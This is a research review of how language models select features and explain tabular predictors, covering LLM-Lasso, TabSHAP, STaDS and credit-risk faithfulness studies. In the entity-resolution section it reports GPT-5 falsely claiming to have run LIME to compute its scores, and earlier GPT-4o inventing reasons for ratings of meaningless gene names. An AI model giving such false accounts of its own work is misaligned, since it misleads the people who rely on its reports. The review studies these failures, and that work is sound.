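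This error is a bias that comes from the feature's name. Averaging five replies makes a score more stable but doesn't remove the bias, because all five rely on the same assumption about income. A second language model trained on similar text may well make the same mistake. It can help to state in the prompt that the borrowers passed an income check or that only 2% have a low income. The 2% figure is a summary statistic that can be calculated without labels, but the model still has to work out how it affects the ranking.

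Li and colleagues found that language models had trouble with unfamiliar gene names when selecting features to predict lung cancer patients' survival times, so they retrieved a description of each gene from a public database. They measured performance by concordance, roughly how often a predictor puts two patients' survival times in the right order. Concordance was 0.631 with all the features, 0.652 with a random 30% of them, and 0.657 with the 30% that the model chose. Most of the improvement came from using fewer features rather than from the model's knowledge of genes.

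### Letting the data correct the ratings

One remedy is to treat the model's ratings as advice and check them against labelled data. Zhang, Sagan and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Lasso*, do this by changing the penalty in LASSO. A language model gives each feature a penalty score $v_j$, for instance between 0.1 for a very promising feature and 1 for an unpromising one. The program then solves

$$\min_{\beta_0,\beta}\;\tfrac12\sum_i\Big(y_i-\beta_0-\sum_j x_{ij}\beta_j\Big)^2+\lambda\sum_j w_j|\beta_j|,\qquad w_j=v_j^{\,\eta}$$

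A feature with a small $w_j$ can enter the regression on weaker evidence. The power η controls how strongly the language model's scores affect the regression. If income has a score of 0.2 and missed payments a score of 0.8, the penalty on missed payments is four times the penalty on income when η is 1 and 64 times when η is 3. When η is 0, both weights equal 1 and the method is ordinary LASSO.

The program chooses the power η by cross-validation, keeping the candidate value with the lowest total error across the splits of the training data. In the accepted-borrowers example, a high power would favour the wrong feature, so with enough records the program should choose a value at or near 0.

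The method can't have a higher cross-validation error than ordinary LASSO on the same splits, because ordinary LASSO is one of the candidates. Zhang and colleagues describe the method as guaranteed never to do worse than ordinary LASSO, but the chosen candidate can do worse on new cases. This is a real risk with few rows, because that candidate may have the lowest error by chance.

To test LLM-Lasso with bad advice, Zhang and colleagues used an unpublished dataset of 161 lymphoma samples, in which two types of the disease had to be told apart by the activity of 1,592 genes. They took the 800 genes that appeared most relevant in a genetics database and replaced their names with random strings. GPT-4o still rated the strings and made up reasons for its ratings. Selecting features by GPT-4o's scores alone was noticeably less accurate than selecting them at random, while LLM-Lasso remained about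 as accurate as ordinary LASSO.

That experiment corrupted half the gene names, not the ratings, so GPT-4o may still have rated the other 792 genes sensibly. Zhang and colleagues did not test reversed ratings, which would give the best features the largest penalties. Cross-validation may detect reversed ratings more easily than partly correct ones, because any reliance on reversed ratings would raise the error sharply.

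Skinner, Guo and Li (2026), in *LLM Sparsity Prior for Robust Feature Selection*, found that partly correct ratings are indeed a weak point. They simulated datasets with 1,000 features, of which only 20 affected the target, and either 100 or 250 cases. Instead of asking a language model, they generated ratings from 1 to 5 with a controlled quality:

$$\phi=1-\frac1p\sum_{j=1}^{p}|r_j-t_j|$$

Here *p* is the number of features, $r_j$ is the rating rescaled from 0 to 1, and $t_j$ is 1 if the feature affects the target and 0 if it doesn't. Perfect ratings score 1, and the random ratings in the simulation scored 0.5. A high score can be misleading when few features matter. Ratings that put one irrelevant feature at 5 and everything else at 1 would score about 0.98, although they identify none of the 20 relevant features.

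With good ratings, LLM-Lasso did much better than ordinary LASSO. When the rating quality was 0.7 or less, the error in its coefficients was up to 1.64 times as large as ordinary LASSO's, even though cross-validation could have set the power η to 0. In the smaller datasets at a quality of 0.7, LLM-Lasso included 35.6% of the irrelevant features rated 5 and none of the relevant features rated 1. Such mistakes are hard to correct when η is high. At η = 10, the largest value in the simulation, a feature rated 1 has nearly ten million times the penalty of a feature rated 5.

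Skinner and colleagues propose a Bayesian method that relies on the ratings less heavily. Each feature starts with a prior probability of belonging in the regression,

$$\theta_j=s\,\frac{w_j^{\eta}}{\frac1p\sum_k w_k^{\eta}}$$

where $w_j$ is now the rating, so a higher value is better, and *s* is the average probability across features. Before seeing the data, the method gives a 50% chance to η being 0, which would make the ratings irrelevant. The data then update this chance along with everything else. Because the ratings change only the starting probabilities, strong evidence can still bring in a feature with a low rating. In the simulations, this method did about as well as its ordinary version when the ratings were random, and much better when they were good.

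The researchers also tried it on unpublished hospital records, which GPT-5.2 can't have memorised. The task was to predict a rise in creatinine, a sign of kidney injury, after heart surgery, using more than 1,000 features in five groups of 163 to 265 patients. GPT-5.2 rated the features from their descriptions. Adding its ratings to a standard Bayesian regression lowered the squared error in all five groups, by 5% on average. With a second type of regression, the ratings helped in four groups, with smaller gains.

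The form of the question had a large effect on the error. When Skinner and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 for the probability that each feature belonged in the regression, and used its answers directly in the standard regression, the error rose in every group. Among female smokers, it was 33% higher than with no advice, while the ratings from 1 to 5 lowered it by 9%. Using the probabilities directly required GPT-5.2 to judge both which features mattered and how many did. With the ratings, it only had to compare features, and the patients' records determined how many to keep.

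## Can a language model identify the feature another model relies on?

When a language model explains a separate predictor, such as a credit score that a bank buys from another company, researchers can check the explanation by altering the predictor's features and computing which one it relies on most. In one of the two main experiments, the prompt showed how the predictor responded to small changes but hid the feature names, and GPT-4 usually identified the right feature. In the other, the prompt gave the real names but only one prediction, and the models did about as well as random choice or worse until the prompt included worked examples.

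### Perturbed rows without names

In *Are Large Language Models Post Hoc Explainers?* (2023), Kroeger, Ley and colleagues introduced In-Context Explainers. They trained a logistic regression and a small neural network on each of four tables: blood donation (four features), reoffending (six), credit card default (ten) and the Adult census data (13). For each of 100 test cases per table, they made 10,000 copies, added a little random noise to every feature, and recorded the trained model's output for each copy. The prompt contained about 16 of these copies, balanced between the two predicted classes. It labelled the features with letters so that GPT-4 could not use general knowledge about income or age.

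Kroeger and colleagues compared several prompts:

- The perturbation prompt lists the altered rows and asks for the most important features in order.
- The prediction prompt also leaves one output blank, and the model fills it in before ranking the features.
- The instruction prompt has the model take each feature in turn, compare the rows where it rose with those where it fell, score it from 0 to 100 and add it to a running ranking.
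- The explanation prompt has no altered rows. It gives four cases with rankings from an existing method, and the model produces a ranking for a new case.

The six rows below come from a prompt about the blood data. Each row shows how far a copy differs from the original case and whether the predicted class changed (1) or stayed the same (0).

| A | B | C | D | Change in output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
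| 0.260 | -0.037 | -0.287 | 0.040 | 0 |
| 0.283 | 0.067 | -0.186 | -0.099 | 0 |
| 0.340 | -0.057 | -0.048 | 0.174 | 0 |
| -0.302 | -0.051 | 0.232 | 0.156 | 1 |
| -0.210 | 0.059 | 0.272 | 0.045 | 1 |
| -0.382 | 0.211 | 0.001 | -0.034 | 1 |

The class changed whenever A fell and C rose, while B and D moved in both directions in each group. Because A and C always moved in opposite directions, most rows don't show which of them mattered more. In the last row, C hardly moved and the class still changed, which points to A. The language model gave the correct ranking: A, C, B, D. But its written reasoning treated A and C as equally strong, so it may have put A first only because A comes first in the alphabet.

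For the logistic regression, Kroeger and colleagues counted a first choice as correct if it was the feature with the largest coefficient. They compared GPT-4 with LIME and with gradient methods. LIME fits a linear model to altered copies of one case. Gradient methods calculate how fast the output changes with each feature, which requires access to the predictor's internals.

| Method | Reoffending | Adult | Credit | Blood |
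|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| LIME | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| GPT-4, perturbation prompt | 0.01 | 0.72 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| GPT-4, with added guidance | 0.27 | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| GPT-4, explanation prompt | 0.49 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.76 |
| SHAP | 0.21 | 0.02 | 0.27 | 0.70 |
| Random choice | 0.13 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.19 |

GPT-4's first choice was correct 72% of the time, averaged over the four tables and the three prompts with altered rows. The 1% on reoffending understates how well it did, because two features there have nearly equal coefficients and GPT-4 tended to list them alphabetically.

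*Rule of Thumb* (2026) points out that using the coefficients as the correct answer favours LIME and gradient methods, which can recover them exactly. SHAP instead measures how much a feature's actual value moved one prediction away from the average. For example, if income has a coefficient of 2 and loan size a coefficient of 1, the coefficients rank income first. But for an applicant with an average income and a loan two units above average, SHAP gives income 2 × 0 = 0 and loan size 1 × 2 = 2, so it ranks loan size first. SHAP's low scores therefore don't mean that GPT-4 explains predictors better than SHAP does.

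The coefficients are also the same for every case, so all 100 cases from a table have the same correct answer. For the blood data that answer is always A, so a model that defaults to alphabetical order would get it right. With the explanation prompt, a model can answer correctly by copying the ranking from an example.

The language model may also be able to guess the answer from the size of the changes. Kroeger and colleagues chose the altered rows either at random or by how confident the predictor was, and the prompts they print seem to use the second method. Rows with confident predictions tend to be ones in which the important features changed a lot. In one printed prompt about the Adult data, feature D changed by at least 0.27 in every row shown, although the noise had a standard deviation of only 0.1. The language model replied that it couldn't determine the important features from the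 data, then guessed from the size of the changes and put D first. D has the largest coefficient, so the first choice was right even though the language model had not worked out how the outputs depended on the features.

The neural network has no single set of coefficients, so Kroeger and colleagues tested reliance more directly, by adding noise to the named feature and measuring the change in the predicted probability. On the Adult data, the average change was 0.160 for the feature GPT-4 put first with the perturbation prompt, 0.224 for the plain gradient's top feature, 0.047 for SHAP's and 0.031 for a random feature. On the other three tables, GPT-4 came close to the plain gradient. Its explanations of the neural network were also better on average than those from a version of LIME limited to 16 rows.

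Unlike LIME's explanations, GPT-4's became less accurate when the prompt grew to 64 rows. Removing the words "Think about the question" from the prompt made no consistent difference on the blood data.

### Real names and one prediction

In *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools*, Geng, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4-turbo, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on credit risk. They trained a logistic regression and boosted trees on 39,239 loans from LendingClub, a US online lender, with 24 named features. Their reference ranking of the features for each borrower used SHAP for the trees. For the regression, it used each coefficient multiplied by the borrower's value for that feature. The test used 500 borrowers, half of whom the predictor had misclassified.

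In one task, the prompt contained the reference ranking and an instruction to reproduce it exactly. The models made one error in 3,000 replies, when Claude changed "Past 2 Years" to "Past 2 Months" in a feature's name. The replies contained only feature names, so the task did not test whether the models could describe the ranking accurately in prose.

In a harder task, the prompt gave the borrower's details and the predicted probability of default, and the language model had to name the four most important features. Some prompts also included two other borrowers with their correct top four. The table shows the average share of the correct four that each language model named.

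| Model | Regression, no examples | Regression, two examples | Trees, no examples | Trees, two examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 0.199 | 0.515 | 0.214 | 0.383 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.064 | 0.415 | 0.233 | 0.321 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.067 | 0.182 | 0.102 | 0.204 |
| Random choice | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.167 |

The models did not recover the SHAP rankings. When GPT-4-turbo and Claude ranked all 24 features for the trees, Kendall's τ over the top 20 was between 0.07 and 0.15, with or without examples. Gemini never returned a complete ranking.

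Without examples, the task was close to impossible, because many different predictors could give the same borrower the same probability. For instance, the table has separate columns for a borrower's lowest and highest credit score. The two differ by exactly four points in every case that Geng and colleagues print, so nothing in the prompt could show which column the predictor used. The models had to guess from general knowledge about lending, and for the regression that knowledge misled two of them. Claude named none of the four correct features for 381 of the 500 borrowers, compared with about 228 expected from random choice.

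The improvement with examples may come partly from the model reusing the feature names in them. The two regression examples list seven different features as correct, and those seven include the top six in the full reference ranking that Geng and colleagues print. If a borrower's four correct features were always among the seven, picking four of the seven at random would score 0.57, above GPT-4-turbo's 0.515. Reusing names would help less for the trees, whose SHAP rankings vary more between borrowers, and the gains there are smaller. A baseline that picks only from the names in the examples would show how much of the gain requires reasoning about the new borrower.

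### Exact answers about a decision policy

Gross and Spieker (2026), in *Automated Testing of LLM-Based Post Hoc Explainers*, tested knowledge that explanations of a policy may draw on. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each situation, such as which way to step on a slippery 4 × 4 grid with holes. They used a model checker, a program that works through every reachable situation, to calculate the highest possible probability of reaching the goal from each square and after each action. These probabilities gave exact answers to questions such as which action is best or worst and which of two squares is safer.

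The test covered seven environments, with up to 20 cases for each type of question, chosen to be difficult.

| Model | Error rate |
|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 15% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 30% |
| Random answers | 49% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 57% |

Qwen3.5's error rate ranged from 1% on the puzzle of ferrying a wolf, a goat and a cabbage across a river to 41% on a job-scheduling task. The river puzzle is famous, so Qwen3.5 may have remembered the solution, though scheduling may simply be harder. In several environments, every model scored exactly 0 or 1 on the questions comparing two situations, which suggests that there were very few cases. Those questions still count as much as the others, so the averages are rough. Gemma 3 1B may therefore be no worse than guessing, and it did about as well as random answers on randomly chosen cases.

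These questions are about the best behaviour in the environment, not about what a particular policy relies on. A model could correctly report that a policy reacts only to the column of the grid without knowing which action is best. So Gross and Spieker go too far, at least for explanations about features, when they argue that a model that gets these questions wrong can't faithfully explain any policy. In small environments, researchers could test reliance exactly by fixing a policy, changing one variable at a time and counting how often the chosen action changes.

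### Telling inference from a good guess

Kroeger and colleagues hid the feature names, so GPT-4 couldn't have succeeded by knowing what usually matters in lending or crime. In the credit study, the prompts without examples gave almost no evidence about the predictor, so any success there had to come from that kind of knowledge. A bank would probably give a model both the feature names and altered rows. A correct answer could then come from general knowledge or from the rows, and we couldn't tell which unless the two suggested different features.

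*Variable names provide priors* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) created this kind of conflict in a related task. Five models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, predicted numbers instead of explaining a predictor. With five labelled rows in the prompt, real names raised the median R² across 20 datasets by 0.343 compared with no names, but names attached to the wrong columns raised it by only 0.046. With 100 rows, the gain from real names fell to 0.04.

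Ma and colleagues also built tasks from physical formulas in which two inputs had the same value in every example, so the examples couldn't be used to distinguish the inputs' effects. The models relied on the inputs' names, and swapping the two names reversed the predicted relationship. As the researchers added examples that contradicted the names, the predictions moved closer to the relationship in those examples. If explanations work the same way, names will have the most influence when a prompt contains few examples or the features are correlated.

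The same swap would work for explanations. Suppose a predictor relies mainly on income and little on loan size, and the prompt contains enough altered rows to show this.

| Labels in the prompt | Answer inferred from the rows | Answer guessed from the names |
|---|---|---|
| Real names | "income" | "income" |
| Income and loan size swapped | "loan size" | "income" |
| Codes | the code for income | any code |

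The rows and the feature names point to different answers only in the swapped version. That version would not detect a model that picks the feature with the largest changes. To detect this, researchers could shuffle the outputs among the rows and leave the inputs unchanged. If the model still names the same feature, it is not using the outputs. Reordering the columns would similarly reveal a preference for the first one.

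The choice of predictor also matters. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) asked language models to predict another classifier's outputs on equal numbers of cases that the classifier had got right and wrong. On several datasets, the models agreed with the classifier more than 70% of the time when given only the class names and nothing about its behavior. When the class names were hidden, the highest-scoring "explanations" were ones that revealed them. Poché and colleagues recommend including extra cases where the classifier is wrong. For feature explanations, the equivalent is to include predictors that rely on unexpected features, since a plausible guess will then usually be wrong.

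A language model might also do better if it could choose which changes to test. In *Are Large Language Models Reliable AI Scientists?*, Geng, Arumugam and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o work out hidden rules from inputs and outputs. With randomly chosen examples, GPT-4o stopped improving after about ten, while a Bayesian program kept getting better. GPT-4o improved again when it could choose its own inputs, but did less well when it only read the results of inputs chosen in an earlier run. A bank could similarly let a model choose inputs to test on the credit score. But the same access would also make it possible to calculate the answer directly, as LIME did almost perfectly for the logistic regressions with 1,000 altered copies of each case.

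## Does a language model rely on the feature it names?

When a language model makes the predictions itself, researchers can compare the features it names with the ones that change its answers. Published comparisons mostly find weak agreement, but several asked the model which features predict the target rather than which ones it had used. One study of record matching did ask models to explain their own decisions. The explanations were much less accurate than direct measurements but still contained some useful information.

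### Deleting a column

Ablation is the simplest way to measure how much a language model relies on a feature. The researcher runs the same prompt with and without the feature's column and scores the feature by the drop in performance. If each prompt contains all the rows, a table with 14 features needs 15 runs.

A drop in performance is an indirect measure of reliance. Suppose a model forecasts default for 100 applicants, and deleting income makes ten correct forecasts wrong and corrects ten others. Accuracy stays the same even though a fifth of the forecasts changed. A model can also use a feature in the wrong direction, for example by predicting a higher risk of default for applicants with a long employment history. Deleting that feature raises accuracy, so a ranking by lost accuracy puts it last, however much the model relies on it. Counting changed forecasts, or measuring the change in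 predicted probability, avoids both problems.

### SHAP over whole fields

SHAP measures a feature's effect across many subsets of the other features. To apply it to a language model, the researcher has to decide what to remove from the text. A model reads "Age: 50" as several tokens, and methods designed for ordinary prose remove tokens one at a time. As Chaudhary, Agarwal and Alladi (2026), in *TABSHAP*, point out, this can turn "Age: 50" into "Age: 0". The model then responds to a newborn applicant instead of a missing age. Their method, TabSHAP, therefore removes the name and value together:

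1. The program writes each row as a list of fields, such as "age:50 workclass:private".
2. It reads the model's probability for each class from the next token, adding together variants such as "Yes" and "yes".
3. It deletes a set of fields, leaves the instructions unchanged, and reads the probabilities again. It tries up to 800 sets per row, including every deletion of a single field.
4. It scores each set by how close the new probabilities are to the original ones.
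5. A field's importance is the average score of the sets that contain it minus the average score of the sets that don't.

The closeness score comes from the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical probabilities and ln 2 for completely different ones:

$$v(S)=1-\frac{\mathrm{JSD}(P,P_S)}{\ln 2},\qquad \mathrm{JSD}(P,Q)=\tfrac12\sum_c P(c)\ln\frac{P(c)}{M(c)}+\tfrac12\sum_c Q(c)\ln\frac{Q(c)}{M(c)}$$

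Here *P* holds the class probabilities with all the fields, $P_S$ holds those with only the fields in *S*, and *M* is the average of the two distributions being compared. If deleting the account balance lowers the probability of default from 0.9 to 0.6, the score is 0.91. The forecast is still "default", so a count of changed answers would miss this effect. But the score has no sign, so it doesn't show whether a field raised or lowered the probability. Step 5 also only approximates the Shapley value.

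Chaudhary and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on census records and heart disease data, then deleted fields in order of importance. The probability of the model's original answer fell faster than when they deleted fields at random or in the order given by SHAP for boosted trees. This mainly confirms that the sampling works, because the importance scores were also computed by deleting fields and measuring the same probabilities.

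On the census data, the language model's ranking of feature importance had a rank correlation of about 0.65 with that of boosted trees. The language model relied more on occupation and education, while the trees relied more on hours worked per week. A bank therefore can't explain a language model's forecasts by training boosted trees on the same table and reporting their SHAP values.

### Three rankings on 15 datasets

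TabSHAP measures reliance without asking the model which features are important. In *Evaluating LLM Understanding via Structured Tabular Decision Simulations*, Li, Xu and Li (2025) compared the features a model relies on with those it names as important. Their benchmark, STaDS, has 15 datasets with 4 to 25 features each, including Adult census records, Pima diabetes, German credit and US Congress votes. They tested nine models: Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1-mini and seven open-weight models with 1 to 8 billion parameters.

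Each prompt assigned the model a professional role, such as labour economist, explained the columns, and listed many rows at once. The model had to return one class for each row. For every model and dataset, Li and colleagues then produced three rankings of the features:

- The stated ranking is the model's answer when asked to order the features by importance.
- The ablation ranking orders the features by how much performance falls when each column is missing.
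- The data ranking orders the features by their mutual information with the target, rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

The table gives the rank correlations for Adult, which has 14 features. The last column is the standard deviation of the change in performance across the 14 deletions, so a value near zero means all the deletions had about the same effect.

| Model | Stated and ablation | Stated and data | Ablation and data | Spread of ablation effects |
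|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4B | 0.55 | 0.39 | 0.55 | not reported |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.25 | 0.48 | 0.19 | 0.07 |
| DeepSeek-Llama-8B | 0.24 | 0.30 | -0.19 | 0.24 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | -0.02 | 0.24 | -0.62 | 0.01 |
| Llama3-8B | -0.05 | 0.44 | -0.18 | 0.00 |
| Qwen3-8B | -0.17 | 0.35 | 0.48 | 0.11 |
| Llama3-3B | -0.34 | 0.12 | -0.42 | 0.11 |
| Mistral-7B | -0.54 | -0.51 | 0.24 | 0.01 |

The ninth model, Gemma-1B, didn't return a usable ranking. For seven of the other eight, the stated ranking matched the data better than it matched the model's own behaviour, although Mistral-7B's matched both poorly. The pattern also holds across the benchmark. Over all models and datasets, stated rankings have an average correlation of 0.22 with the data rankings and 0.06 with the ablation rankings. These averages are 0.54 and 0.17 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 0.43 and 0.07 for GPT-4.1-mini. On the Pima data,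 GPT-4.1-mini's stated ranking had a correlation of 0.91 with the data and -0.10 with its own ablation ranking.

Li and colleagues conclude that language models "explain plausibly but act unfaithfully". A model can predict well even when its stated ranking of features differs from the ranking found by ablation. Whether that difference is unfaithfulness depends on what the researchers asked and how well they measured reliance.

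### Problems with the comparison

The stated ranking came from a prompt for features "in order of their importance for predicting the target variable", which is a question about the data. A perfect answer would match the data ranking, whatever the model's own forecasts depended on, so a high correlation with the data isn't evidence that a model misreports its own behaviour. The ranking prompt also showed the correct class for each row, while the prediction prompt hid the classes of the rows to be predicted. The models could therefore have used the labels to rank the features but not to make those predictions. Testing faithfulness would require asking the model which features it had used for its predictions.

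Most of the correlations are also too uncertain to interpret individually. Only 16 of the 132 correlations between stated and ablation rankings are statistically significant at the 5% level, and about seven would be significant by chance alone. Six of the 16 are negative. Three of the 16 are perfect correlations or perfect reversals over what appear to be three features, and two random orderings of three features match or reverse each other a third of the time. None of the eight correlations in the first column for Adult is significant, including Mistral-7B's -0.54.

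The ablation rankings may be noise where deleting columns hardly changed performance. GPT-4.1-mini's accuracy on Adult was 47%, and its average F1 over the two classes was 0.32. A model would get these scores by giving nearly the same answer for every row, in which case it would rely little on any feature. The published accuracies suggest that the test had about 100 rows, so a spread of 0.01 corresponds to about one answer, and the order of the 14 features depends on one or two answers. Mistral-7B's spread was just as small.

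In an extreme case, the car evaluation dataset, the spread was 0.00 for four models, so their ablation rankings consist almost entirely of ties or tiny differences. Yet their correlations with the stated rankings range from -1.00 to 0.54.

A larger spread isn't necessarily better evidence that a model relies on particular features. DeepSeek-Llama-8B had the largest spread on Adult, which Li and colleagues interpret as reliance on a small set of features. But its scores show that it gave the same answer for every row counted when all the columns were present. Switching to the other answer would have changed its scores little, because the two classes were about equally common. The large changes more likely came from replies that were too short or otherwise unusable. If so, they show which deletions disrupted the format of the reply, not which features the model used.

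Ablation also hides reliance on information that appears in more than one column. The Adult dataset records education twice, once as a category and once as a number, so deleting either column leaves the information available. *ModelLens* (2026) reports the same problem in a system that recommends AI models. A model's name and its description were each useful alone, but deleting one had little effect while the other remained. A Shapley-style analysis showed that both contributed.

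For these reasons, STaDS is good evidence that a model's stated ranking of features can't replace measuring which features it relies on, but much weaker evidence that models give false accounts of how they make predictions.

### First choice and rank correlation

A correlation over the whole list is also a poor test of whether a model relies most on the one feature it names. Suppose two language models forecast default from five features and give the same ranking of them. A researcher deletes each feature in turn and counts how many forecasts change.

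| Feature | Stated rank | Model A: forecasts changed | Model A: rank | Model B: forecasts changed | Model B: rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Account balance | 1 | 21% | 2 | 30% | 1 |
| Income | 2 | 24% | 1 | 1% | 5 |
| Years in job | 3 | 6% | 3 | 2% | 4 |
| Loan size | 4 | 3% | 4 | 3% | 3 |
| Age | 5 | 1% | 5 | 4% | 2 |

For model A, the differences between stated and measured ranks are 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0. For model B, they are 0, 3, 1, 1 and 3. Spearman's formula gives

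$$\rho_A=1-\frac{6(1+1)}{5(25-1)}=0.9\qquad\qquad \rho_B=1-\frac{6(9+1+1+9)}{5(25-1)}=0$$

Model A has the higher rank correlation but names the wrong feature, while Model B names the right one with a correlation of zero. Model B's other four features barely affect its forecasts, so their order is weak evidence of how the model works and could easily change in another run.

Top-one agreement is the share of cases in which the named feature is the one the model relies on most. It gives the opposite result, 0 for model A and 1 for model B. With five features, random choice would be right 20% of the time. But 0 is too low for model A, because the balance has almost as large an effect as income. Dividing the effect of the named feature by the largest effect of any feature gives a better score, 0.88 (21/24) for model A and 1 for model B. A feature nearly tied for the largest effect then scores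 close to 1, which matters when features overlap.

### The direction of an effect

Two studies of financial data checked a different kind of statement, about whether a higher value of a feature raises or lowers the predicted probability. Both used SHAP, but instead of deleting the fields of hidden features, they filled them with values from five typical profiles of the data. This keeps every prompt complete but requires many runs of the language model. With 21 features, explaining one borrower takes about 440 runs, and explaining 250 borrowers takes about 110,000.

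*Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (AlMarri, Marti and colleagues, 2025) used loans from LendingClub, as did the study of credit risk explanations described earlier. Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 7B each estimated the probability that a borrower would repay, using 21 features and no examples. Their AUROCs were 0.65, 0.67 and 0.61, compared with 0.73 for boosted trees trained with LightGBM.

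The table gives the average size of the SHAP values for some of the features.

| Feature | LightGBM | Gemma | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sub-grade | 0.062 | 0.046 | 0.038 | 0.004 |
| Grade | 0.013 | 0.079 | 0.065 | 0.025 |
| Annual income | 0.026 | 0.031 | 0.037 | 0.014 |
| Interest rate | 0.022 | 0.019 | 0.048 | 0.005 |
| Length of loan | 0.023 | 0.002 | 0.008 | 0.000 |
| Share of credit limit in use | 0.018 | 0.044 | 0.021 | 0.005 |

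LightGBM relied most on sub-grade, whereas grade had the largest value for all three language models. The lender's grades run from A to G and its sub-grades from A1 to G5, so the sub-grade contains the grade, and the predictors may be using much of the same information from different columns. They differ more clearly on length of loan, which LightGBM used and the language models barely used.

In separate prompts, the researchers asked the models whether each feature would affect the application positively, negatively or not at all. They then compared the answers for two features with the SHAP values. All three models answered that a higher debt-to-income ratio makes repayment less likely. Llama's and Qwen's SHAP values agreed, but Gemma's showed that high ratios raised its predicted probability of repayment. For sub-grade, all three models' answers matched their SHAP values. Two features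 are too few to estimate how often such mismatches occur.

AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues (2025) made this comparison systematically in *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do*. They tested four models on loan repayment, the bankruptcy of Polish companies and the expiry of financial workers' licences in Hong Kong, with 47 numerical features in total. They counted a feature's effect as positive if the correlation between its values and its SHAP values was above 0.1, negative if it was below -0.1, and neutral otherwise. One version of the prompt asked only for the direction of the effect, and another also asked for a brief explanation.

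| Model | Correct directions out of 47 | Correct when also asked for an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 23 | 27 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 21 | 21 |
| Mistral 7B | 14 | 16 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 11 | 14 |
| Random choice | about 16 | about 16 |

Asking for an explanation raised the total number of correct directions only from 69 to 78 out of 188. Of the 12 model-task combinations, seven improved, four got worse and one stayed the same. AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues describe the gain as moderate but consistent, and every model did improve, by 1.6 to 8.3 points, when the percentages for the three tasks are averaged.

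The improvement probably didn't come from reasoning either. The required format puts the direction before the explanation, so a model that followed it answered before writing any reasons. The longer instructions may have changed the answers, or the gain may be due to chance.

The question's wording could also explain some of the errors. The researchers asked what impact the feature would have "on the classification task". A model could reasonably answer "positive" because the feature helps with classification, even if higher values make bankruptcy less likely. In the two bankruptcy examples the researchers plot, the models answered "positive" while their SHAP values fell steeply as the feature rose. This misunderstanding may also be why Qwen did worse than random choice.

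The prompts in this comparison also contained only a description of the task and the feature's name, so the models couldn't see any forecast and had to answer from general knowledge. AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues suggest that words such as "profit" and "liabilities" shaped the answers, and recommend replacing feature names with codes as a check. The SHAP values have weaknesses too, because some of the models predicted licence expiry worse than chance, and a single correlation can't describe an effect that rises and then falls.

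Still, the results are a warning for a bank that wants to describe a language model's forecasts. Even Gemma, the most accurate of the four, gave the wrong direction for 20 of the 47 features. Many of the errors involved the features with the largest SHAP values.

### Explaining a decision about two records

In *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?*, Teofili, Firmani and colleagues (2026) asked models to explain their own decisions. Entity resolution means deciding whether two records, such as two shops' camera listings, describe the same thing. In a single reply, each model (GPT-5, Claude 4.6 Sonnet or Llama 3.1 8B) gave its decision, a score for how much each feature contributed, and a changed version of the records that should reverse the decision. The ten datasets included newly generated fictional books and car parts, which the models can't have seen in training.

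Teofili and colleagues tested whether a model relies on the features it scores highest. They removed the top-scoring 10% of features from each pair of records, then the top 20%, and so on up to 90%, rerunning the model each time and plotting its F1 against the share removed. If the model relies on those features, F1 should fall quickly and the area under the curve should be small. They compared the models' explanations with those from CERTA and LEMON, two methods that measure reliance by changing the records and rerunning the model.

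| Test | Models' own explanations | Methods that rerun the model |
|---|---|---|
| Area under the removal curve (lower is better) | 0.15–0.32 | below 0.10 |
| Proposed changes that reversed the decision | 63–81% | 82–100% |

The figures are for whole features, and the results for individual words were similar. CERTA's proposed changes always worked, partly because it keeps copying values from another record until the decision changes. The models had to propose a change without trying it. The study doesn't include a random ordering of the features as a second comparison, which would have shown how much better than chance the explanations performed.

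The rankings also depended on the prompt. Teofili and colleagues used a plain prompt, one that asked for step-by-step reasoning, and one with ten worked examples. For Claude and Llama, Kendall's τ between the rankings from different prompts was often between 0 and 0.5. GPT-5 was more consistent, with an average of about 0.6. Asking for reasoning or giving examples made GPT-5's and Llama's scores for whole features more faithful, but made little difference for Claude.

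The researchers then asked each model how it had calculated its scores for 20 pairs of records. Claude described a rule of thumb that gives positive scores to features on which the records differ and negative scores to features that match. Llama described a different method from one pair to the next. GPT-5 usually said it had run LIME and gave the formulas, although in several replies it called its numbers "illustrative placeholders". LIME runs the predictor on many altered copies of a case, which a model can't do while writing one reply, so GPT-5's claim to have run it was false even where its scores were useful.

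The models' explanations do seem to contain some information about which features the models rely on. Teofili and colleagues built ELLMER, a hybrid method that runs CERTA or LEMON on only the features that the explanations score highest, usually about half of them. With CERTA, the area under the removal curve differed from the full method's by an average of 0.01, and ELLMER needed a small fraction of the computation. If the models' scores were uninformative, this shortlist would often leave out the most important feature, and the results should be clearly worse.

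*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) provides further evidence that explanations are informative. One set of models predicted another model's behaviour more accurately, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, when given that model's explanations. For the best models, the explanations corrected about a third of the wrong predictions. An explanation can help even if it is incomplete or doesn't identify the most important feature, for instance by revealing a general rule that the model tends to follow.

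### Objections to faithfulness tests

*From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) argues that the usual tests of faithfulness don't suit language models' explanations of themselves. Most of these tests, like ablation, change the input and observe the output. The paper's objections concern random variation, sensitivity to wording, and the effects of removing information.

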